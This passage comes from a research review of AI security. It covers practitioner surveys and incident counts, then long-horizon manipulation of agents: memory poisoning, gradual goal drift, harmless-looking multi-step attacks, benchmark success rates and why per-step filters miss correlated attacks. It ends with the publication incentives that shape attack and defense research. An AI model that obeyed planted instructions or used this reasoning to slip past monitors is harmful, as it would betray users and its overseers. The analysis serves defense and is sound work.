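The sample limits how far these percentages apply. Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about six percentage points, but that assumes a random sample, and these participants volunteered. Nine people who looked at the 2022 questionnaire declined to fill it in because they felt that they knew too little or that the topic didn't concern them. Three quarters of the companies in the 2023 survey were headquartered in North America or Europe.

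### Surveys on language models and agents

By design, the 2023 survey covers chatbots only briefly and does not cover the agents that companies have deployed since. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people at 17 organizations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The interviewees work in security operations centers, the teams that monitor an organization's networks for intrusions.

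The team asked participants to rate five risks of using language models in their work. Participants rated over-reliance highest, because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer could miss a real intrusion. The team had chosen consequences rather than attack methods, so the list left out prompt injection and data poisoning, but many participants brought them up anyway. One had found a misconfigured Copilot assistant that exposed the salaries of all employees. Another wanted ready-made plans for responding to attacks on language models. The study can't show whether participants fear prompt injection more than over-reliance, because they rated only over-reliance.

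Participants had often planned safeguards but not implemented them. Nearly all suggested reducing invented answers with retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant documents before answering, but only one reported using it. A survey of which protections people favor would therefore overestimate how well their systems are protected.

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 operators of communications, energy and water services in Australia. At 26 of the 27, participants described unapproved use of public AI tools as common, and one estimated that 80% or 90% of people did it. Participants reported no major incidents and no use of agents. However, these answers come mostly from senior staff whose monitoring often misses such activity, so they might not know about an attack through an unapproved tool.

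A vendor's poll from the same period had very different results. According to TechInformed, the security company Proofpoint surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in January 2026 and found that 76% of organizations were testing or rolling out autonomous agents. Half of those with AI security controls had still experienced a suspected or confirmed AI-related incident. The difference may be because utilities are more cautious than other companies, but "AI-related" is also a broad term, and Proofpoint sells security products. In the 2022 survey, only five of 24 reported circumventions turned out to be attacks on machine learning once respondents described them, and a similar check could lower Proofpoint's figure considerably.

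Official UK figures suggest that few businesses have done much to protect their AI. The government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) ran from August to December 2025. According to a summary for businesses, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those had security measures for it. That is about 7% of all businesses, while phishing had affected 38%.

Less information is available on spending. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mounting GenAI Cyber Risks Spur Investment in AI Security* describes an industry survey of more than 3,000 IT and security professionals, who named malware, phishing and ransomware as the most common attacks of the past year. Nearly 60% reported using biometrics, and 47% reported using passwordless logins. These measures protect accounts, including those used to access AI systems, but they wouldn't stop an AI assistant from following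 instructions in an email.

For agents, a survey like the one from 2023 would need different questions about access, covering who can write to the inboxes, shared documents and memory that an agent reads, and what the agent can do without approval.

### Where surveys and incident records agree

Practitioners and incident records both suggest that attacks on AI systems are rare compared with ordinary security failures. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al., 2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from neglecting standard security and privacy practices. Only 4.1% of practitioners gave outsiders both the inputs and the parameters needed to calculate gradients directly, which helps explain why Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of gradient-based attacks on a phishing detector.

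These sources agree, but they are not fully independent. Grosse led the surveys and the collection of incidents, and helped write the paper by Pustozerova and colleagues, which cites the 2024 collection as evidence that attackers prefer cheaper methods.

Practitioners' reports and public records conflict most clearly on prompt injection. Security staff brought it up without being asked and OWASP's voters ranked it first, but it ranks low in the public records. The surveys aren't enough to resolve the conflict, because participants often cited demonstrations rather than attacks they had suffered.

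Over-reliance on language models, the risk that security staff rated highest, could cause damage that never appears in an AI incident database. If an analyst misses an intrusion because a model labeled it harmless, the company will probably record an ordinary breach. The risk wouldn't be reflected in a count of attack papers either, since nobody has to attack the model.

In 2023, three years before the distillation accusations, about a third of surveyed practitioners gave outsiders the access needed to extract a model. Access alone therefore doesn't predict incidents. The survey didn't measure how valuable each model was to an attacker.

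Surveys and incident databases both depend on a victim noticing the attack. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice one. The answers centered on 50 and were so widely spread that the team judged them unusable. Even when surveys and databases agree, they may both miss attacks that nobody detected.

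## Manipulation of agents over many steps

Long-horizon manipulation takes longer to work than an instruction hidden in a web page, which usually takes effect while an agent is working with the page or not at all. Surveys and incident databases contain little about such manipulation, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Influence that builds, waits or spreads

An attacker can manipulate an agent gradually within one conversation or task. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent whose user wants the cheapest product. If many product descriptions each slightly favor a particular brand, the agent may start choosing by brand, though no description tells it to ignore the user. An attacker can also ask for a series of actions that each look harmless but together do something the agent would have refused as a single request.

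An attack on an agent's memory can cause harm weeks later. The agent reads a document, saves a false statement from it as a fact or a user's preference, and acts on that statement in a later session. The attack works only if the agent saves the statement, keeps its meaning when summarizing its notes, retrieves it during a relevant task, and follows it. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after the first session. Of the 34 attacks on memory or reference material that Truong-Le and colleagues cataloged, 31 take effect only when the agent retrieves the poisoned material.

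*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives an invented example in which a customer-support agent reads a refund request containing hidden instructions to approve the customer's later claims without checking them. Six weeks later, the agent approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Each session's log looks ordinary on its own, so an investigator would have to connect the two sessions to see the attack.

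Influence can also pass between agents. An agent may trust a message from another agent more than it trusts a web page, and if it summarizes the message before passing it on, the next agent can't tell where the content came from. How far influence spreads depends on how the agents are connected. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares two studies that varied the connections. Agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable to tampered messages in one study, but leaked relatively little private information in the other.

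The amount of research on long-horizon manipulation depends on which of these mechanisms one counts. Truong-Le and colleagues' review includes four sources on attacks against goals and planning. Adding attacks on memory and on communication between agents raises the count to between 21 and 37, depending on how many sources cover more than one class. Some of those attacks take effect immediately, so even 21 may be too high.

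### Research by layer and time scale

Chu's survey measures the imbalance more directly. It sorts 116 papers published between January 2021 and April 2026 by the part of the agent system they concern and by the time between when an attack is planted and when it causes harm. The seven parts, or layers, are the model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, communication between agents, the outside suppliers of models and software, and governance, which includes the logs people use to hold agents accountable. The seven layers and four time scales form a grid of 28 cells.

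| Time scale | When the harm happens | Entries in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | While the model is processing the malicious input | 63 |
| Within a session | Later in the same session | 42 |
| Across sessions | In a later session, through the agent's memory | 21 |
| Not tied to sessions | Gradually, with no single malicious input, or whenever a trigger activates a backdoor | 18 |

A paper can appear in more than one cell, so the 116 papers produce 144 entries. The two fast columns have 105 entries (73%) and the two slow columns have 39 (27%). The number about slowly manipulating a working agent must be lower than 39, because the last column also includes backdoors that an attacker plants during training.

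Chu's rules for selecting and sorting papers may have skewed these numbers in both directions. To include recent work, Chu admitted 26 papers from 2025 and 2026 with few citations because they covered sparsely filled parts of the grid, which could make slow attacks look better studied than they are. When a paper's time scale was unclear, Chu chose the faster one, which could make slow attacks look less studied. One person did all the sorting, and Chu claims no better accuracy than plus or minus one paper for any cell.

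The three outermost layers, from communication between agents to governance, have only nine entries in the two slow columns, or 6.3% of the total. Chu argues that the most severe threats are in this neglected area, but the survey doesn't measure severity, and one of its examples of a severe threat, corruption of long-term memory, is in the memory layer, outside this area. The grid therefore shows where there is little research, but not which gaps leave severe threats understudied.

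Seven of the 28 cells have no defense. According to Chu, three of the seven contain documented attacks, but the survey's table has papers in six. One of the six is the cell for backdoors in the model itself, and the survey describes several such attacks, so three is probably too low.

A cell can count as defended even if nobody has tested the defense. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairs in which a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack. Nobody had tested the safeguard against that attack in 382 of the pairs (58%), and the safeguard gave strong protection in only 32 of the 278 tested pairs.

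Chu also found that none of ten benchmarks for agent security covered either of the two slowest time scales. The ten include HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the main benchmarks in the audit by Iyer and colleagues. Without a benchmark that covers these time scales, researchers can't tell whether defenses against slow attacks are improving.

That finding was already slightly out of date in April 2026. AgentLAB, which Chu doesn't list, appeared in February with a memory-poisoning test that plants false memories in one phase and exploits them in another. Chu also describes a backdoor benchmark, BackdoorLLM, and puts it in the slowest column, though it tests models rather than agents.

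### Benchmarks since April 2026

Researchers have since published at least four benchmarks for memory poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced MPBench in June, with 3,240 test cases. Two more followed in July. *MemPoison* (2026) starts from 900 case prototypes in which the false material comes from a user, a tool or another agent, and *MemSecBench* (2026) follows poisoned memories from storage through harm to repair. The newest, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and has 155 sequences of tasks, some of them 60 sessions long.

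Benchmarks now exist for attacks that span sessions, though some cover only a short period. Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting an attack and measuring its harm. MPBench tests only one follow-up session, while most of MemoryDojo's longer sequences would meet the recommendation.

Research covers the slowest time scale less well. AgentLAB tests gradual shifts in an agent's goal, but only within a single task. *MemSecBench* cites another benchmark, MemEvoBench, on the risks of "memory misevolution," which appears closer to the long-term drift that Chu describes.

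A September 2026 review by Baek and colleagues also found few studies of slow attacks. It examines 22 experimental studies that released code, data or other materials. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven tested a defense. Attacks across sessions received less attention than prompt injection, jailbreaks and attacks through tools. Of the 11 benchmarks in the review, only AgentLAB was designed for long-horizon attacks.

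None of the four newer benchmarks is among those 11. MemoryDojo came out after the review, and the others may have appeared too late or lacked public materials. Baek and colleagues warn that the gaps they found apply to the selected studies, not the whole field. Both reviews include InjecAgent, AgentDojo, AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts would be.

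### An experiment on gradual pressure

Jiang and colleagues tested six models on AgentLAB's 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments. Other models ran the attacks. One planned the attack, another wrote the messages and revised them in response to what the agent did, and a third judged whether the attack had worked. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully completed the malicious task.

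In one type of attack, a user tries to persuade the agent over up to seven turns. In another, the user requests tool actions that each look harmless, over up to 20 turns. The remaining types manipulate the agent through material it reads. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Persuasion | Harmless-looking actions | Gradual change of goal | Injected task, many steps | Injected task, one step | Memory poisoning |
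|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78 | 96 | 92 | 93 | 82 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53 | 90 | 67 | 87 | 51 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 94 | 79 | 80 | 63 | 63 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 | 95 | 74 | 22 | 2 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 | 96 | 16 | 43 | 41 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 73 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 39 |

Splitting a malicious task into harmless-looking actions worked at least 73% of the time on every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never completed an injected task. The paper reports an overall attack success rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the model's five long-horizon rates average 60.2%.

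Jiang and colleagues compared long and short attacks only for injected tasks. Using many steps raised the average success rate across the six models from about 40% to 54%. The difference was large for Llama-3.1 and GPT-5.1 but only two percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash.

This comparison favors the long attack because it adapted to the agent's behavior, while the one-step attack used a fixed message. Some of the long attack's advantage therefore probably came from adaptation rather than length. In a separate test on two of the models, success rose more steeply with extra turns than with extra rounds of rewriting. But each extra turn also gave the attacker new feedback, so this test doesn't fully separate the effect of length from that of adaptation. A fairer test would let the one-step attacker revise its message as often as the long attacker does.

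Research on chatbots has the same difficulty. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that attacks succeed more often as conversations get longer. *AMT-X* (2026) describes an earlier study in which human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time over several turns, against defenses that let through only a few percent of automated single-turn attacks. That comparison changes both the number of turns and who is attacking. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that it is often unclear why multi-turn attacks work.

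*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that, on average, about half the messages in a successful multi-turn jailbreak were enough to get the same result. This suggests that extra turns often help an attacker find a request that works, rather than simply wearing the model down. If so, limiting the number of attempts could help as much as monitoring a conversation for gradual pressure. But the study was of chatbots, and its main tests used conversations of at most five turns, so the result may not hold for an agent that has taken dozens of actions.

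Jiang and colleagues conclude that defenses designed for one-step attacks generally don't carry over to long ones, but their results are more mixed. A detector that looks for malicious instructions in what the agent reads cut the success rate of multi-step injections from 93% to 7% on Qwen-3 and from 80% to 13% on GPT-4o. It also cut the success rate of attacks that gradually change the agent's goal from 74% to 8% on GPT-5.1, which suggests that the supposedly subtle material was fairly easy to recognize.

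The defenses were less effective against the other attacks. The same detector lowered the success rate of memory poisoning on Qwen-3 only from 48% to 41%. A safety reminder in the agent's instructions cut the success rate of persuasion on GPT-5.1 from 60% to 21%, but attacks using harmless-looking actions still succeeded 76% of the time. None of these defenses examines the combined effect of the whole series of actions.

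### Experiments on memory poisoning

Dash and colleagues tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent did a task that involved malicious material. They then checked whether the agent had saved the attacker's message and, if so, whether the message influenced a related task in a new session.

OpenClaw saved the message in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Saved messages influenced later behavior 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

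Both agents used the same model, so most of the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them. The features that make HERMES easier to poison also help it remember useful things, so a company choosing between the two would have to weigh convenience against security. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal that one agent is easier to poison than the other.

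The team also tried four detectors designed for prompt injection. The most accurate, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples. It caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Two other detectors flagged about half of the harmless examples. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory poisoning helped little, and PromptArmor got slightly worse.

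Dash and colleagues suggest checking information when the agent saves it and recording where it came from, but they didn't test this. They also didn't include a one-step attack for comparison. For email, web browsing and some other kinds of work, they gave the agent the malicious text directly, labeled as outside material, so the results might be different if the agent found the text itself.

MemoryDojo does allow a comparison between immediate and delayed effects. Yang and colleagues added a malicious instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna and repeated part of the experiment with three other models. They tested both a plain instruction and one automatically tuned for each memory system. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Luna on 93 sequences, each limited to one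 kind of work, such as banking or travel.

| Memory system | Plain: first session | Plain: later tasks | Tuned: first session | Tuned: later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25% | 21% | 19% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 23% | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| Letta | 24% | 15% | 26% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 21% | 8% | 10% | 21% |
| Memora | 23% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

The plain instruction was more likely to work in the first session than in any given later task, but there were 709 later tasks and only 93 first sessions. With A-MEM, it worked in 21% of later tasks, or about 149, compared with about 24 first sessions. Later tasks made up most of the successful attacks in all five systems, so the lower rate per task is misleading.

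With tuned instructions, the later rate was higher than the first-session rate in every system. Tuning also made the attack less visible at first in three of the five systems. With Graphiti, only 4% of first sessions showed any effect, but the attack succeeded at least once later in 30% of the sequences, so testing only the first session would have missed most of the problem.

The attacks were much weaker when the agents had more in memory. In another set of sequences, which mixed four kinds of work, the agents began with about 50 earlier conversations in memory. The success rate in later tasks ranged from zero with Letta to 5% with Memora, but the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the Memora sequences. Experiments that start with an empty memory probably overstate the danger to an agent that someone has used for months, at least for each task.

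Deleting a poisoned memory may not end the attack, because the agent may already have acted on it and saved a record that repeats the attacker's instruction in new words. With tuned instructions, these later copies were involved in 37% to 63% of the sessions in which the agent retrieved poisoned material, depending on the memory system.

Yang and colleagues tested no defenses, and few researchers have worked on cleaning up after an attack. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues cataloged, 14 repair or remove compromised material and two help an organization recover. Most of the rest are meant to prevent or detect attacks.

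### Why the experiments are expensive

Long attacks take many more runs to study than short ones. For GPT-5.6-Luna alone, MemoryDojo's combinations of sequences, memory systems and attacker goals add up to at least 35,000 task sessions. Stopping after the first session would have reduced this to about 2,200. Neither figure includes the earlier conversations the team had to load into each memory system, or the work of tuning the attacks.

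The number of possible paths also grows quickly with the number of steps. If an agent has three plausible actions at each of 20 steps, there are almost 3.5 billion sequences of actions. A research team can run only a tiny fraction of them, and changing one early action can change the result. Baek and colleagues point out that the same model and prompt can behave differently if the memory, a tool's response or another agent's message changes. To repeat an experiment, researchers need to know the starting contents of the memory, the versions of the tools and the agent's permissions, but papers don't always record all of this.

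Success is also hard to define. All three teams report an "attack success rate," but they measure different things. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent saves the malicious message, while Jiang and colleagues require the agent to complete the malicious task. Yang and colleagues use the term only for the session in which the attacker planted the instruction, and measure later effects separately. An attack that makes an agent save a false statement it never uses would count as a success in the first study and a failure in the other two.

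Baek and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether an attack changed the model's response, changed the agent's plan or actions, or caused real damage to an outside system. That would help with most attacks, but gradual drift would still be hard to classify. A shopping agent that starts to prefer one brand may have been manipulated, or it may have learned what its user likes. Researchers would need to know what the agent should have learned to call the change an attack.

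The results may also be out of date by the time researchers can compare them. The experiments on AgentLAB and MemoryDojo appeared nine months apart and have no models in common. The success rate for multi-step injections ranged from 0% to 93% across models in AgentLAB, so researchers can't safely apply one model's figure to another. Testing each new model on the same sequences would fix this but repeat much of the work.

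### How often a filter notices a long attack

A long attack gives a defender more chances to notice it. If an attack takes 20 steps and a filter has an independent 10% chance of catching each one, the filter misses every step with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It therefore catches at least one step in about 88% of attacks.

The filter detects far fewer attacks if an attack that gets past it at one step also tends to get past it at the others. Suppose four out of five attackers make every step look like routine business, and the filter catches none of those steps. For the remaining fifth, it catches each step half the time. The average is still 10% per step, but the filter detects only about 20% of attacks. In the extreme case, where it catches either every step of an attack or none, it detects just 10%.

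The filter's misses are probably somewhat correlated, because one attacker usually plans all the steps and can disguise them in the same way. PromptArmor's results are consistent with this, since its catch rate depended heavily on the type of memory attack. A developer who tests a filter on isolated steps and assumes its misses are independent could greatly overestimate how well it protects an agent.

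The filter also has to detect the attack before the harm occurs. If the harm happens at step 11, only detection in the first ten steps can prevent it. If the chances of detection at each step are independent, the probability of catching at least one of those ten steps is 65%, not 88%.

False alarms add up in the same way. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, the same as PromptArmor's false alarm rate. It would interrupt about 18% of legitimate 20-step tasks. If one task in 1,000 is an attack, a company that runs 100,000 tasks would catch 88 attacks and receive about 18,000 false alarms, so staff would soon ignore the warnings.

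A monitor that reads all 20 steps together could detect a pattern that no single step reveals. It would also make only one decision per task, which could reduce false alarms. To detect memory poisoning, though, it would need records from earlier sessions, perhaps going back weeks.

### Are the attacks rare or just unnoticed?

Skeptics have good reasons to treat long-horizon manipulation as a minor threat for now. Public records contain almost no cases of memory poisoning, even though practitioners rank it among the most important risks. Simpler attacks also often work. In AgentLAB, the fixed one-step message succeeded at least 41% of the time on four of the six models. An attacker who can get an immediate result has little reason to plant a false memory and wait for the right task.

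Waiting also adds risks for the attacker, because the agent might lose the false statement when it summarizes its notes, or the company might replace the agent. Even a long-running theft doesn't require manipulating an agent's behavior over many steps. In a case Chu describes, a compromised email tool secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker for an extended period.

Some cases that researchers cite as real are also weaker evidence than they seem. Dash and colleagues mention "real-world incidents" involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but the Gemini and Bedrock cases were demonstrations by security researchers. Chu's survey opens with three "production incidents" but describes them only as things that could happen.

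The main reply is that few organizations would notice these attacks. Chu cites a study in which fewer than 20% of companies' agent deployments had any monitoring across sessions. Mia and colleagues found that a defense can make an agent's final answer safe while its planning, memory or use of tools remains compromised, so checking only the answer can miss an attack. When Microsoft looked for attempts to alter assistants' memories, it found them at 31 companies. Agents with long-term memory are also fairly new, and attackers may not have had much time or reason to target them.

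This reply weakens the skeptics' evidence but doesn't show that the threat is large. The experiments show that such attacks can work, but the researchers chose the targets and often started with the agent's memory empty. The experiments also don't show how many attackers are trying these methods.

The skeptics' point about simpler attacks may become less convincing as models improve. On GPT-5.1, the one-step message worked only 2% of the time, while a series of harmless-looking actions worked 95% of the time. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 0% and 73%. The first attack comes from outside material and the second from the user, so they aren't interchangeable. Still, an attacker who can no longer succeed with one instruction has more reason to try a longer approach.

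## How publication and disclosure rules shape what gets studied

Researchers might avoid attacks that take many sessions to test, partly because of the cost and partly because a conference has to accept the resulting paper. Companies also influence what gets studied by deciding which flaws outsiders may report and which ones they will pay for. Conference and company rules are public, but their effect on researchers' choices is hard to measure because there is no record of the papers that nobody wrote.

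### Attack and defense papers in 16 reviews

Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards finding weaknesses more than fixing them. Zhang collected 16 systematization papers on AI security and privacy and sorted the works they cite into attacks and defenses by main contribution, excluding surveys, benchmarks and works with no dominant contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

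Zhang claims only that the imbalance is consistent enough to suggest that defenses are lagging, not that the two numbers should be equal. But the size of the imbalance depends heavily on which reviews are included. The table shows the ratio recalculated from each review's totals. Except in the first row, a paper counts once for every review that cites it.

| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defense papers | Ratio |
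|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Certified robustness methods prove mathematically that small changes to an input can't alter a model's answer. The review of these methods cites 162 defense papers, 29% of the total. The review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and only five defense papers. The ratio between attack and defense papers ranges from almost even to almost two to one, depending on which of these two reviews is excluded.

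As Zhang notes, the five most attack-heavy reviews each focus on a particular kind of attack, and the most defense-heavy ones tend to focus on a kind of defense. A review of black-box attacks would cite few defenses however many existed. Four of the 16 reviews have no such focus, covering machine-learning security in general, conflicts between defenses, explainable models and quantum machine learning. Together these four cite 196 attack papers and 176 defense papers, a ratio of 1.11. Attack papers probably outnumber defense papers, since 12 of the 16 reviews cite more attack papers than defense papers (11 by the paper's count), but the difference may be small.

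Zhang also gives a higher average attack-to-defense ratio of 2.15 across 15 other surveys. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites twice as many attacks as defenses and another cites twice as many defenses as attacks, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though neither side leads overall. The average also leaves out a survey of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model, which has 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers. Together, all 16 surveys that have both counts contain 641 attack papers and 442 defense papers, a ratio of 1.45.

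### Ratios by conference

Zhang next sorted the papers by where they appeared. These are the ratios of attack papers to defense papers at the main conferences.

| Security | Ratio | Machine learning and AI | Ratio | Computer vision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 | ICLR | 0.95 | CVPR | 4.64 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 | ICML | 0.84 | ICCV | 10.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 | NeurIPS | 0.82 | ECCV | 17.00 |
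| ACM CCS | 1.95 | AAAI | 0.71 | | |

Security venues together published 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, a ratio of 2.10. AI venues, including the vision conferences, published 332 attack papers and 297 defense papers, a ratio of 1.12. Zhang concludes that security research has a norm of favoring attacks, because all four leading security conferences lean toward them.

However, the mix of reviews could explain much of this difference. Papers on certified robustness probably appear more often at machine-learning conferences than at security conferences. If 100 of the defenses from that one review came from AI venues, excluding them would make the ratio for those venues about 1.7. The review of black-box attacks may have raised the figures for the vision conferences, since many such attacks target image classifiers. Some counts must also be small. A ratio of exactly 17 could mean 17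 attacks and one defense, and a second defense paper would then halve it.

Even perfect counts of published papers couldn't show that reviewers prefer attacks, because the published ratio depends on two things:

published attacks ÷ published defenses = (submitted attacks ÷ submitted defenses) × (acceptance rate for attacks ÷ acceptance rate for defenses)

Security venues publish 2.10 attack papers for every defense paper. This could reflect researchers' preferences alone, if they submitted attack and defense papers in that ratio and reviewers accepted both kinds at the same rate. It could also partly reflect reviewers' preferences, if researchers submitted about 1.5 attack papers for every defense paper and reviewers accepted 20% of the attack papers but only 14% of the defense papers.

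Overall acceptance rates can't separate these cases. *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) reports that the conference accepted 211 of 1,311 valid submissions, or 16%. It had received 694 submissions the year before. The acceptance rate was 20.3% in the summer round and 14.5% in the much larger fall round. The 167 reviewers wrote 3,629 reviews, more than 20 each on average, and NDSS warned of "reviewer fatigue". Tired reviewers might prefer claims that are quick to check, and confirming that an attack worked on one model is usually quicker than confirming that a defense holds up in general. Nobody appears to have tested whether this affects decisions.

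### Why attacks may be easier to publish

Some of Zhang's explanations for the imbalance have more evidence behind them than others. One is that attack papers can show novelty more easily, because researchers can try a known attack on each new model. As an example, Zhang cites *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), which describes a surge of papers on membership inference after the GPT models came out and finds that many of them used weak or flawed tests.

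Membership inference is easy to test badly. If the records known to be in the training data are several years older than the comparison records, an attack could tell the two groups apart by their vocabulary and achieve a high success rate without learning anything from the model. The surge that Meeus and colleagues describe fits Zhang's explanation, but it is a single case, and flawed tests may result from haste rather than a preference for attacks.

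Another explanation is that an attack has to work only once, while reviewers expect a defense to withstand attackers who adapt to it, on several models and datasets, without making the system much slower or less accurate. The evidence for this is better, though still indirect. In one of the 16 reviews, Carletti and colleagues examined attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates devices share in federated learning. These attacks are often strongest when a device computes an update from a single record, a condition unusually favorable to the attacker. Suya and colleagues reviewed black-box attacks and found that papers often used convenient threat models.

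These reviews show that researchers test attacks leniently, but they don't show that reviewers would reject a defense tested the same way. A stricter standard for defenses would also be reasonable. Many published defenses have failed, and a false claim that a defense works can leave people unprotected, which is worse than the research time that a false claim about an attack may waste.

Attacks can also be easier to demonstrate than defenses are to build. Horváth and colleagues found that researchers could use fairly accessible laboratory equipment to copy neural networks from a device's physical signals, while preventing this might require new hardware. But Du and colleagues found that simple software changes can block some attacks on federated learning, although the changes need careful tuning to avoid making the model less useful.

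Some of Zhang's other explanations are closer to conjecture. Exposing a flaw in a trusted system makes a simple, surprising story, whereas a later paper can overturn a claim that a defense works, so researchers may see attacks as lasting discoveries and defenses as temporary repairs. Duddu and colleagues found that defenses can interfere with one another, so a method that makes a model more robust may weaken privacy. Reviewers can also ask about this interference, but Zhang provides no reviews or rejection letters showing that they reject papers because of it.

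The last explanation is that companies keep their defenses private. Nayan and colleagues reviewed ways to extract models from phones and other devices, and knew of no industry defenses against several of the threats. Companies may have such defenses but not describe them publicly, because they would gain little by doing so. If so, some of the imbalance arises because counts of published papers miss private defenses, and better incentives for academics would do little to change that part.

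These explanations concern attacks and defenses in general, so they don't directly explain why researchers study jailbreaks so much more than service disruption. The resources a study requires probably matter too. A basic jailbreak study needs access to a chatbot, a list of prohibited requests and a way to grade the answers, while a study of memory poisoning can need tens of thousands of sessions.

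### Jailbreaks as a contest over success rates

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (Rando, 2025), an essay presented at the ICLR conference, compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, a contest in which teams competed for the highest accuracy at recognizing images. Early jailbreak papers exposed new weaknesses. For instance, the automated search method GCG produced text that often worked on several models. In Rando's view, many later papers make small changes to a method already known to work and report a success rate a few percentage points higher. A common example is a new fictional scenario for a role-playing jailbreak.

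Rando argues that these gains matter little, since researchers still test models with the original GCG method rather than its slightly improved successors. But researchers may also be using GCG to compare their results with older papers, so its popularity is only weak evidence that the field learned nothing from the newer methods.

Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold, which can let an attacker run their own code. After an early paper explained how to exploit this flaw, researchers didn't write hundreds of papers on minor variations. The influential later work found fundamentally different ways to exploit it or developed protections, such as placing programs at unpredictable locations in memory.

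According to Rando, a jailbreak paper deserves a place at a major conference if it breaks a defense that others claim is robust, finds a new kind of weakness, or explores a new threat model, such as attacks on agents or on systems that process images. A paper contributes little if it only shows that a small change gets an attack past the latest patch, because researchers already know that these patches don't fix the underlying weakness.

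The essay doesn't count how many papers are incremental, but figures from Iyer and colleagues allow a rough check. Jailbreaks had nearly the same share of taxonomy entries as of distinct attacks, so the average jailbreak entry covered about as many attacks as the average entry for other classes. By this measure, jailbreak research is no more repetitive than the rest of the field. However, attacks listed under different entries may exploit the same underlying weakness, which is the repetition Rando objects to.

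Rando also records three replies from colleagues. One is that people are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers need to help. Rando agrees, but thinks that reflecting before starting a project is still useful. Another is that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this too, but would prefer newcomers to work on more promising problems where possible. The reply about incremental papers is probably the strongest of the three, since a student can finish a modest jailbreak study in a few months and learn the methods needed for harder work.

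The third reply is that systems are becoming harder to jailbreak. Rando grants this, but attributes most of the progress to closed commercial products with many components, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to learn what works. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that weak evaluations had already slowed progress on simple problems, such as resisting tiny changes to images, and that problems with language models are less clearly defined. Researchers can still compete on success rates without agreeing on what counts as success.

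### What security conferences ask for

Complaints about unrealistic attacks predate ChatGPT. In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, judged attacks by whether they had a new idea, a real target and a realistic threat model. He urged researchers to study attacks on content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, where an attacker may have few chances to query the model and know little about how it works.

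Some conferences now have rules about disclosure. The table summarizes the most recent calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and the 2026 disclosure guidelines for USENIX Security.

| Conference | Rule for papers on attacking or defending AI | Rule on reporting flaws to those responsible |
|---|---|---|
| ACM CCS 2026 | A plausible threat model, unless the authors justify leaving it out | Authors discuss steps such as responsible disclosure |
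| USENIX Security 2026 and 2027 | A threat model that covers the attack's practicality | Normally as soon as researchers find the flaw |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | None specific to AI | By the deadline for answering reviewers |
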